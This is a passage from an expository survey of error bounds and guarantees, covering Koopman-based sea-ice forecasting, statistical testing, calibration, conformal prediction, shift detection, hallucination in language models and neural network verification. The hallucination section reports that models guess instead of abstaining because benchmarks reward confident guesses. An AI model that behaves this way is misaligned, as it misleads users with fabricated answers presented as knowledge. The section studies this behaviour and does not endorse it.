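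The bound also applies to an average over states. If the bound is 0.1, the error can exceed 0.5 on at most 4% of states (by Chebyshev's inequality), but a forecaster doesn't know whether today's state is one of them. So although the method computes a separate bound for each pattern, it doesn't give a per-input guarantee.

### From discarding eigenvalues to searching for them

Colbrook, Lorna Ayton and Máté Szőke had already used the residual in *Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022). One of their algorithms runs EDMD and discards every eigenvalue whose residual exceeds a chosen tolerance. This removes spurious eigenvalues but can't recover any that EDMD missed.

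The newer algorithm starts from a grid over the complex plane rather than from EDMD's eigenvalues. It computes the smallest residual at each grid point and searches nearby for points where the residual is lowest. As the data grow, it refines the grid and adds observables, using the modulus of continuity to decide how many observables the snapshots can support. If the system preserves measure, a residual of 0.05 at z means the spectrum has a point within 0.05 of z. A large residual is less informative, because a bigger dictionary might contain an observable with a smaller residual.

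Colbrook and colleagues tested the algorithm on the Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a ball rolling between two valleys:

dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −γy + x(1 − x²).

There is no friction when γ = 0, and when γ = 0.3 the ball nearly always settles in one of the valleys, at x = 1 or x = −1. They simulated the ball's motion from 10,000 random starting points, for five steps of 0.3 time units each. Each observable depends on the distance from a centre, and they used clustering to choose the centres. They then drew fresh snapshots (50,000 for the maps of the residual with 500 observables) and repeated the experiment ten times.

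EDMD and the new algorithm used the same data and dictionary. As the dictionary grew, the new algorithm converged with and without friction, while EDMD kept producing spurious eigenvalues. The results were similar for two chaotic systems, a recording of a heartbeat and measurements of sea surface height. On a periodic flow past a cylinder, EDMD converged too.

These comparisons score each method by the largest residual among its outputs. This favours the new algorithm, which searches for small residuals, but it is reasonable for anyone who wants to rely on each reported eigenvalue. The Duffing test is also easier than most real problems because its equations are known, so the researchers could work out how sharply F varies.

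### Seventeen patterns in the Arctic

For Arctic sea ice, no one has a formula for F. Colbrook and colleagues used monthly satellite estimates of ice concentration, the fraction of each grid cell that ice covers, from 1979 to 2021. The grid has 432 by 432 cells of 625 km² each, and 97,877 of them are at sea. The researchers interpolated to fill a gap around the North Pole and three missing months in the 1980s. They defined a state as six consecutive monthly maps. Each observable measures how close a state is to one recorded state, so there are as many observables as snapshots.

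Most of EDMD's eigenvalues had large residuals, and the researchers kept 17 as reliable. One describes the mean ice cover and eleven describe the yearly cycle and its harmonics. The other five decay, and would have been hard to tell from the spurious eigenvalues without the residuals. Their mean decay time is 233 months (about 19 years), or a loss of 0.43% a month (|λ| ≈ 0.9957). The simplest of the five modes is concentrated in the Barents and Kara Seas.

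The other four decaying patterns appear to combine this slow decay with the seasons. That is encouraging, because the product of two eigenfunctions of K should also be an eigenfunction, and its eigenvalue should be the product of theirs. Colbrook and colleagues report correlations of about 0.98 between the computed patterns and the ones this rule predicts. This check doesn't depend on the size of the residuals.

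The decay itself is harder to certify. An eigenvalue of 0.9957 is only 0.0043 from 1, so a residual much larger than 0.004 couldn't distinguish slow decay from no decay. The theorem also assumes that the system preserves measure, which means K never changes the size of an observable and no pattern can truly decay. If the ice has decaying patterns, it doesn't preserve measure, and a small residual alone no longer guarantees that the spectrum is nearby. For the ice, Colbrook and colleagues make the weaker claim that the residuals bound how closely each pattern follows its rule over time.

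The satellites have also recorded only one decline, lasting a little over two of these decay times. Colbrook and colleagues call the link between their patterns and the observed ice loss "likely nuanced", because the loss has not been steady. Kondrashov, Sudakow and colleagues, in *Accurate and robust real-time prediction of September Arctic sea ice* (2026), start their modelling from 2006 because September ice extent has varied widely since then without a long-term trend.

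### Forecasts against IceNet and SEAS5

To make a forecast, the method writes the current ice map as a sum of patterns, drops those with large residuals and multiplies each remaining pattern by its λ at every step. In one experiment, Colbrook and colleagues made 132 three-year forecasts, one starting in each month from 2005 to 2015, using only earlier data to train the method for each. The method beat a standard version of dynamic mode decomposition, particularly at long range.

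In another, the task was to predict whether each grid point would have at least 15% ice, one to six months ahead, from 2012 to 2020. The researchers compared the method with IceNet, a deep-learning model from 2021, and SEAS5, a physics-based model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Beyond one month ahead, the Koopman method classified more points correctly than either, and its lead grew as the forecasts extended further ahead. All the methods are poor at predicting summer ice, which depends on how thick the ice is when it starts to melt.

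IceNet has 44 million weights and took more than a day to train on a graphics processor, whereas the Koopman method trained on a laptop in under a second. It used at most 510 observables, so its matrix had at most 260,100 entries.

These are ordinary test scores, and the error bounds don't guarantee them. The researchers use the residual to decide which patterns to keep, but a bound on the forecast error would also have to cover the part of the ice map that those patterns can't represent. They chose the cut-off by looking for the "elbow" where the curve of sorted residuals bends. They also used one type of dictionary to find the patterns, another for the three-year forecasts and a third for the comparison with IceNet. Each choice may be sensible, but a real-time forecaster would have to make it before seeing the results. The scores for IceNet and SEAS5 come from the IceNet paper.

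### Newer sea-ice models

IceNet, from 2021, is the only deep-learning model in the forecast comparison, although the University of Cambridge announced that the method outperformed "current leading AI models". Sea-ice forecasting has advanced since then. *Advancing global sea ice prediction capabilities using a fully coupled climate model* (Gregory, Bushuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that corrects the ice in a physical climate model as the model runs. The researchers tested two versions on 72 one-year forecasts that started between 2018 and 2023.

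One version used a network trained on simulations with feedbacks between ice, ocean and atmosphere. It reduced errors in nearly all the Arctic forecasts and more than halved the error in Antarctic winter ice extent four to six months ahead. The other version's network was trained without feedbacks from the atmosphere. Conditions in the forecasts differed from its training data, including surface water that was much less salty in parts of the Arctic, and its corrections became too large. In the Antarctic, it set off feedbacks that left the simulated summers free of ice.

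Kondrashov and colleagues have a record of real-time forecasts, issued before anyone knew the outcome. Their method also breaks the ice record into oscillating patterns, which they relate to the Koopman operator. Their average summer prediction of September ice extent, which totals about 5 million km², was within 0.3 million km² of the observed value for seven years in a row, leaving out 2020, when every model performed poorly.

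These results can't be ranked against Colbrook and colleagues' scores. Kondrashov and colleagues predict one total for September, while Gregory and colleagues measure errors in concentration over later years and use a different satellite product. A fair comparison would run all the models on the same months and grid, with every choice fixed in advance.

### What a short, noisy record can support

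The doubling map also shows that a residual can be misleadingly low when there is too little data. Suppose a user had only the first row of the table, where g is √2 both before and after. The eigenvalue 1 would then have a residual of 0, although its residual is 1 with all four rows. More generally, if there are as many independent observables as snapshots, EDMD can fit every snapshot perfectly, and a residual computed from those same snapshots is 0 for every eigenvalue, true or false.

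This is a real concern for the sea-ice dictionary, which has one observable per snapshot. The reported residuals differ widely, so the calculation avoided the simplest form of the problem. Colbrook considers dictionaries larger than the data in *Another look at Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2024), but the residual is exact only in the limit of large data sets, and the Arctic provides only twelve new snapshots a year. Eayrs, Labe and colleagues argue in *Reliable AI Sea Ice Forecasts Depend on Sustained Observations* (2026) that reliability depends on continuing the measurements.

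Maps of ice concentration also don't contain the full state that the theorem requires, because they omit the thickness of the ice and the heat in the ocean below it. Two nearly identical sequences of maps could therefore lead to different ice the following month. In that case, there may be no single rule F on the maps, let alone one with a known modulus of continuity.

Some features do survive poor data. In *Deficiency of equation-finding approach to data-driven modeling of dynamical systems*, Zhai, Lucarini and Lai (2025) removed 20% to 50% of the data from simulations of the chaotic Lorenz system, filled the gaps with machine learning and used a standard method to recover the equations. The recovered equations differed greatly from the true ones and from each other, yet dozens of their leading Koopman eigenvalues agreed. But this agreement doesn't prove that the eigenvalues are genuine.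 Zhai and colleagues computed them by dividing the space of states into boxes, whereas in Colbrook's setting the Lorenz system has no eigenvalue except 1.

### Error bounds for other solvers

Numerical analysts have long checked solutions by computing residuals, the amounts by which a solution fails to satisfy its equations. A small residual does not guarantee a small error. For example, the equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001 have the solution x = 1, y = 1, but the wrong answer x = 2, y = 0 satisfies the first equation exactly and misses the second by only 0.0001. To turn the residual of a finished solution into a bound on its error, called an a posteriori error bound, we also need to know how strongly the problem amplifies small errors. For the Koopman spectrum, we can infer this from measure preservation.

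Another approach is to check whether a computed answer is the exact answer to a slightly different problem. If the difference is no larger than the uncertainty in the data, numerical analysts accept the answer as being as good as they can expect. *On residual bounds of the EDMD solution to the eigenvalue problem* (Drmač, 2026) applies this idea to EDMD. If the residuals are small, the computed eigenvalues are exact for an operator close to K. However, that operator usually doesn't correspond to any dynamical system. Drmač therefore treats the forecast as a path that nearly obeys the true rule, and uses shadowing theory to find a true path close to it. His result is about that true path, which may start from a slightly different state. He says the theory connecting approximate spectra to long-term forecasts had been incomplete, and he leaves many technical details of his own framework to future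 work.

For a learned solver of a known equation, the residual is easier to compute, because we can substitute the output into the equation. Physics-informed neural networks are trained to make this residual small. Suppose a network's output v starts at the right value and satisfies the equation u′ = −u to within 0.001 at all times. Then its error never exceeds 0.001, because the equation damps errors. If the equation is u′ = u, errors grow, and the bound reaches about 22 by time 10. Training checks the residual only at selected times, so the bound also requires a limit on how much the residual can vary between them.

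Without such a check, a good fit can mislead. Lu and Tsai (2025) show in *Numerical Artifacts in Learning Dynamical Systems* that the numerical scheme used in training can cause a method to misidentify a damped oscillator. In future work, Colbrook and colleagues hope to extend their bounds to dictionaries that neural networks learn.

Substituting the output into an equation is a useful check only if the equation is right. Gregory and colleagues added a neural network to their climate model because the model's equations misrepresent the ice. The network's corrections would increase a residual computed from those equations, even when the corrections brought the forecast closer to the satellite measurements.

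## What test scores, stated confidence and prediction sets guarantee

A hospital can measure a tumour detector's error rate on held-out scans and calculate how far the error rate on future scans could be from it. It can't check an individual answer of "tumour" by substituting it into an equation.

### From a test score to an error rate

Suppose the detector has an unknown error rate p over all the scans it will meet, and gets a share p̂ of n test scans wrong. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how misleading the test can be:

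P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting ε to 0.01 and the right-hand side to 0.05 gives n = ln(40)/0.0002, so about 18,400 independent test scans are enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. A margin of a tenth of a point requires 100 times as many. Because the inequality holds for any predictor and any kind of input, it can require more scans than a particular case needs. If the error rate is around 2%, a standard approximation gives about 750 scans for the one-point margin.

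The test scans have to be independent draws from the population on which the hospital will use the detector. If 18,400 scans come from 500 patients, they carry much less information than the formula assumes. The developers also can't have used the test to choose the model. If they try 1,000 versions and keep the one with the best score, some of that score is luck, and a guarantee that covers all 1,000 versions at once needs about 53,000 scans. Even that assumes they fixed the versions before seeing any scores, whereas developers usually adjust their models after each result on a public benchmark. (The labels in the test set also have to be right, and often some of them aren't.)

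### Failures too rare to count

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. So after n trials with no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a detector makes no errors on 300 scans, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 scans without an error.

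For systems that must almost never fail, testing would take impractically long. NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined the case of flight-control software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A typical requirement is a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about ten billion hours. At that rate, it would take 1.14 million years on average to see a single failure with one test unit, and 114 years with 10,000 units.

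Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". A rough calculation shows why. If all failure rates are treated as equally plausible at the start, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of getting through the next 1,000.

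Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take only 16 days. Many learned classifiers fit this exception, since a computer can run a detector on a million scans in far less time than a hospital takes to produce them. But someone still has to establish the right answer for each scan, so the supply of labelled cases limits the testing.

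### Self-driving cars

In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The rule of three gives 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. One death would raise the figure to about 435 million. To estimate the cars' own death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The paper concluded that test driving could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

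Waymo runs driverless taxis for paying passengers in five US areas. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, close to the 275 million miles. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places.

| Vehicles in crashes, per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
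| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The top row amounts to about 3 crashes where the human rate predicts about 58. A 95% interval around a count of 3 goes up to about 9, which would still be 85% fewer than predicted, so chance can't explain the gap. The results have also been stable. Waymo reported a 92% reduction at about 170 million miles and 94% at more than 220 million, although the totals are cumulative, so most of the miles behind the second figure were already counted in the first.

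Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it says its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, and an equally dangerous fleet would have a 5% chance of causing none. So even a fleet with no deaths would only now be reaching the usual threshold for statistical significance.

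Waymo compiles these figures itself, but from crash reports that it has to file with the federal road-safety regulator. It also publishes the data. Some of its choices make its cars look worse in the comparison. For example, it doesn't raise the human rate of serious crashes to allow for those that nobody reported to the police. However, the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, which could make Waymo's cars look better. To address the age of the cars, Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, led by the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than cars built between 2018 and 2021. Waymo says it can't yet make a similar comparison with sober drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

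The record covers ordinary city streets, not motorways, in cities that don't get much snow. It also pools many versions of the software, so it isn't strictly a test of the current one. Lorenzo Strigini, whom Jones (2025) quotes in the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, agrees with RAND's conclusion but points out that the calculation assumes neither the system nor its use changes. Waymo approves each new release through a separate safety process and treats the crash record as a check on that process.

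The formulas also treat failures as independent, so a rate per million miles gives little warning of an event that affects many cars at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and a number of Waymo cars stopped in the street. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, says the remote staff who assist the cars appear to have been overwhelmed.

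### Calibration

All these figures describe a system's overall record. Calibration concerns the probability that a predictor attaches to each answer. Stated exactly, it requires that for every t, a share t of the cases to which the predictor gives probability t turn out positive. This detector, for example, is perfectly calibrated on 1,000 scans:

| Stated chance of a tumour | Scans | Scans with a tumour | Share with a tumour |
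|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 90% | 200 | 180 | 90% |

Of the scans, 340 show a tumour. A program that ignored the scans and answered "34%" every time would also be calibrated, but it would be useless. To distinguish the detector in the table from such a program, forecasters use scores that also reward probabilities close to 0 or 1 when they are right. One is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a tumour, 0 for none), where lower is better. It is 0.122 for the detector and 0.224 for the program that always answers 34%.

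A calibrated system can also be wrong about particular groups if its errors cancel out. Suppose that of the 200 scans in the bottom row, 150 came from a new scanner, and 144 of those (96%) showed a tumour. The other 50 came from an old scanner, and 36 of those (72%) showed a tumour. A patient scanned on the old machine is told 90%, when 72% would be more accurate. In 2018, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a stronger requirement called multicalibration. It requires calibration within each of a large collection of groups, which may overlap, such as patients over 60, patients scanned on the old machine, and patients who are both.

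Narrow groups again leave few scans to judge by. With 50 scans, the true share for the old scanner could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. Multicalibration also provides no guarantee for groups outside the collection, so its guarantee covers averages over narrower groups but not individual scans.

### How well language models' confidence matches their accuracy

A language model's confidence could mean the probability that the network assigns to an answer, a percentage stated in its reply, or whether the model answers when "I don't know" is an option. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the probabilities larger models assign are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But most people ask chatbots open-ended questions.

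Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, measured whether models answer only when they are sure enough. They used the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, which ask for short facts, such as the years a given Mexican politician was vice president, and stated with each question how they would score the reply. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and "I don't know" scores 0. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if p is above L/(1 + L). So answering is worthwhile only above 75% if the penalty is 3 points, and only above 90% if it is 9.

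Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025, had negative scores when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 and when it was 9. Of the questions they chose to answer, each model got fewer than 75% right at a penalty of 3 and fewer than 90% right at a penalty of 9. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough to avoid a negative score.

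The test used default settings and one set of questions about obscure facts, so it doesn't rank the four models or show how they behave on other tasks, such as arithmetic. Its result agrees with *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which describes language models as systematically overestimating how likely they are to be correct.

### Prediction sets

A model's probabilities can be used to construct a guarantee even if they are unreliable. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed, replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen frequency. The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps. Suppose the detector gives probabilities for "clear", "infection", "benign nodule" and "tumour", and the hospital will accept sets that miss the true label 10% of the time.

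1. Take 99 labelled scans that played no part in training. These are the calibration scans.
2. Give each of them a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true label.
3. Sort the scores and call the 90th smallest q. (With n scores and a miss rate α, q is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.)
4. For a new scan, report every label whose score would be at most q.

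If q is 0.85, the set contains every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. When the model gives a new scan 70% for tumour, 20% for benign nodule, 7% for infection and 3% for clear, the hospital reports "tumour or benign nodule".

The theorem guarantees that the set contains the true label with probability at least 90% if the 99 calibration scans and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change the probability of any outcome. If they are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new scan's score, computed with its true label, is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. The set misses the true label only if that score is one of the ten highest, which has a probability of 10%.

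This argument holds even if the model is bad. A bad model gives high scores to true labels, which raises q and makes the sets larger, perhaps until they always contain all four labels. The size of the sets therefore matters as much as the 90%. Exchangeability matters more, and distribution shift breaks it. Arctic ice maps from the 1980s and from this year aren't exchangeable, because the ice has declined.

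The 90% is also an average, both over possible draws of the 99 calibration scans and over patients. Long-run coverage varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, which 9,999 scans would reduce to 0.3. If a tenth of patients use the old scanner, the sets could contain the truth for 45% of them and for 95% of those on the new one, and overall coverage would still be 90%. The hospital can fix this disparity by calibrating the sets separately for each scanner.

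A doctor who acts only when the set contains a single label can be wrong more often than the overall miss rate suggests. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients get single-label sets, and all 100 sets that omit the correct label are among them. Then 12.5% of the labels she acts on are wrong, even though only 10% of all sets miss and the theorem holds exactly.

A 90% guarantee for each individual patient would be better, but no method can provide a useful one for every population without extra assumptions. Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved versions of this result in the 2010s. The reasoning is similar to that for the adversary on the disc. If the inputs vary continuously, none of the calibration scans is exactly like today's. The right answers could be completely different in a tiny region around today's scan, and the calibration data would almost certainly look the same. A method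 that guaranteed 90% in every such population would have to include those different answers in its set too. When the answer is a number, this makes the interval infinitely long on average. Assuming that similar scans have similar answers avoids the problem, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption being true.

### Abstaining, and testing for a shift

A predictor can give no answer instead of a large set. Suppose a detector makes 50 errors on 1,000 test scans, and the hospital passes the 200 scans with the lowest confidence to a radiologist. If 42 of the errors are among those 200, the error rate on the other 800 is 1%. The hospital needs to know both this error rate and how many scans go to the radiologist.

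Using low confidence to flag errors works when the two occur together, which is doubtful on inputs unlike the training data. Some theorists therefore study predictors that can reject unfamiliar inputs. In PQ learning, which *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) discusses, the predictor must both rarely reject familiar inputs and rarely accept an unfamiliar input and get it wrong.

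That paper also develops a test for whether a batch of new, unlabelled inputs has shifted in a harmful way. The test trains a second classifier to agree with the original on the old data but disagree with it as much as possible on the new batch. If the second classifier can disagree far more on the new batch than on fresh cases from the old source, the training data did not determine the right answers for the new batch. Harmless shifts, such as a slight change in brightness that doesn't affect the classifier, should pass the test.

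A statistical test that finds no shift doesn't prove that a classifier will be accurate on the new data. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) defines a stronger guarantee. The learner gets labelled examples from the old source and unlabelled ones from the new, and either rejects the new data or accepts it and outputs a classifier. If it accepts, the classifier must, with high probability, have low error on the new data. The learner must also nearly always accept when the inputs haven't shifted, which rules out always rejecting.

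The guarantee rests on a comparison between classifiers. Let the discrepancy be the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the class under study, between how often the two disagree on old inputs and how often they disagree on new ones. Nobody needs labels to measure that. Then every classifier h in the class satisfies

error on new data ≤ error on old data + discrepancy + λ,

where λ is the smallest total error, old plus new, that any single classifier in the class can achieve. So a learner that finds a small discrepancy can vouch for h, as long as λ is small too.

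The learner cannot check λ from unlabelled data. If a hospital's pathologists change their definition of a tumour, the scans look the same and pass every test, but the detector is wrong more often. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* acknowledges that learning is hopeless when the old and new data are unrelated. Computing the discrepancy is also hard in general, though *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024) gives fast tests for well-studied combinations of classifier and training distribution. The field's first successes included halfspaces, which split the inputs with a single flat boundary and are much simpler than the networks that read scans.

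### Why language models guess

Language models can abstain by writing "I don't know", but they often invent an answer instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes these errors to pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and their persistence to the way developers grade models afterwards.

The argument about pretraining starts with a set V of true statements and a much larger set E of plausible false ones. For each person's birthday, for example, one date is right and 364 are wrong. The researchers turn the language model into a classifier, which labels a statement "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. They test the classifier on a mixture, half of it true statements from the training distribution and half random falsehoods. Then

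err ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where err is how often the model's own output is false, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at that threshold.

This is because twice the classifier's error rate is the share of falsehoods it accepts plus the share of true text it rejects. Each accepted falsehood has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so the model generates accepted falsehoods at least as often as the first share. A calibrated model gives the rejected statements the same total probability as they have in real text, which is the second share. True statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, and falsehoods account for the rest. So if no one could learn to tell right birthdays from wrong ones, a calibrated model will state many wrong ones, even after training on error-free text.

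Kalai and colleagues also estimate how often a calibrated model should be wrong. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once. By a principle that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of new birthday statements will be about people whose birthday doesn't appear there at all. A calibrated model has to guess in those cases, so it should be wrong at least about 20% of the time. The exact theorem subtracts correction terms, which lower the 20% to about 8% with a million training statements and 18% with 100 million. Country capitals, by contrast, appear many times in training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

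After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it more helpful and truthful, which may not preserve its calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. Once calibration is lost, the theorem no longer implies that the model must make things up. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to grading. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

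| Replies to 100 questions | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that always guesses | 30 | 70 | 0 | 30% | −40 | −180 |
| Model that often abstains | 27 | 13 | 60 | 27% | 14 | −12 |

The remedy they propose is for existing benchmarks to state a penalty with each question, as in the SimpleQA test. In the same experiment they tried a simple way to reduce errors: the model answers twice, then checks whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Under ordinary grading this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy in all four models, so a developer who wanted a high score would leave it out. When the questions stated the penalties, it raised the score of every model at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

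### Replies to the argument

The bound applies to calibrated models that have learned to imitate text, and Kalai and colleagues don't claim that errors are unavoidable in general. A program that used a table of facts and a calculator, and answered "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, also says that hallucination isn't inevitable, because models can abstain. Xu and colleagues published a proof in 2024 that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs, but much of the apparent disagreement is about whether an honest abstention is a failure. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, they count any difference between the model's output and the correct one as a hallucination, which includes "I don't know" whenever the question has an answer.

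Guessing maximises the score on most benchmarks, but this doesn't show that benchmarks are the main reason models guess. Developers also train models on human judgements of which reply is better. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that people often prefer confident, fluent replies to hedged ones, so this training rewards a plausible invention more than an admission of ignorance. If so, changing the benchmarks would leave an important cause in place. The SimpleQA experiment shows that stated penalties for errors would favour a model that makes fewer of them, but it didn't test whether a model trained under those rules would hallucinate less.

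The scheme also treats all errors as equally bad, although a wrong expansion of an acronym matters less than a wrong weight limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that any stated penalty is better than none. Their theory fits questions with a single answer better than requests for a biography, in which one sentence out of twenty might be false. Giving the model a search engine reduces errors but doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

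### Do later models abstain more?

On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. The later GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, was slightly lower. Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini was the more accurate of the two once the questions stated the scoring rule, so it had previously abstained on some questions it could answer.

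Results for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, point the other way. According to the website Live in the Future, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that the model answered 57% of the questions in a knowledge benchmark correctly, a record at the time. On nearly nine in ten of the remaining questions, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, which works out to about 38 wrong answers and 5 or so abstentions per 100 questions. These figures are second-hand and come from a different benchmark and a larger model than the SimpleQA comparison, so the two results don't establish a trend.

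## Mathematical proofs about a neural network's behaviour

A trained neural network is a fixed formula, so people can sometimes prove what it will output for every input in a region, including inputs that nobody has tested. Researchers call this formal verification. Unlike a test score or the guarantee for a prediction set, such a proof holds for each input rather than on average.

The property to prove has two parts, a region of inputs and a set of allowed outputs. The network satisfies the property if every input in the region gives an allowed output, and any input in the region that doesn't is a counterexample. For the tumour detector, the region could be all versions of one scan in which no pixel's brightness changes by more than 2%, and the allowed outputs could be those in which "tumour" gets the highest score. There are too many versions to test one by one. Even a scan with only 100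 pixels and three possible brightness levels for each would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ versions.

### A network whose output is always zero

Most networks that researchers verify alternate between weighted sums and a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. A simple example has one input x, between 0 and 1, and two hidden units that both compute ReLU(x). Its output y is the first unit minus the second. The output is always 0, but someone who didn't know this might want to prove that y never exceeds 0.3.

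Interval arithmetic carries the lowest and highest possible values through each step. Each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, or [−1, 1]. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The calculation does not account for both units receiving the same x, so it allows one unit to be 1 while the other is 0.

We can fix this by writing each unit as a formula in x. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) = x, so y = x − x = 0.

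If x can be anywhere from −1 to 1, no single straight line describes ReLU(x), because it bends at zero. But it always lies between the lines x/2 and (x + 1)/2. Therefore y is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2, and by the same argument at least −1/2. This range is half as wide as the interval result, but still too loose to prove the bound of 0.3. Splitting the problem at zero completes the proof. Both units equal x when x is positive and 0 when x is negative, so y = 0 in either case.

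Carrying lines like these through every layer is called bound propagation. The best current tools combine it with splitting, in a method called branch and bound. They compute bounds for the whole region and, if these are too loose, split the region or handle the two cases of one ReLU separately. They repeat this on each part until they have proved the property everywhere or found a counterexample.

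### Why the cases multiply

Each ReLU that could be on either side of its bend can double the number of cases. Twenty of them give about a million combinations, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice, many combinations are impossible. In the example above, the two units always switch together, so only two of their four combinations can occur. Good bounds also establish which side of the bend many units are on, so those units don't need to be split into cases.

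Splitting the inputs has a similar problem. To prove by interval arithmetic alone that y stays within 0.01 of zero, we would have to cut the range from 0 to 1 into 100 pieces. Cutting each of five inputs that finely would give ten billion pieces, and a small colour image has 3,072 inputs.

Probably no verifier can avoid this growth on every network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 100 test networks that encode logic puzzles. Solving a puzzle means determining whether some choice of true and false for its variables satisfies a list of short conditions. A verifier that was fast on every network could solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no method can do that. This argument is only about the worst case, however, and four tools solved all 100 test networks,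 which had up to 100 variables.

A complete verifier always finds a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time. Bound propagation without splitting is incomplete because it may return "unknown". SuperSimple, an entrant in the 2026 competition, looks for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It proved 544 properties, while the winner, which uses splitting, proved 1,982.

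### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's internals, so it works for networks of any size. The user adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common label. If the original input changes slightly, the new distribution of noisy copies still overlaps heavily with the old one, so that label's share of the results can't fall by much.

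Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved an exact version of this in 2019. Suppose the noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has a probability p above one half. Then the majority label stays the same for every change to the input smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58.

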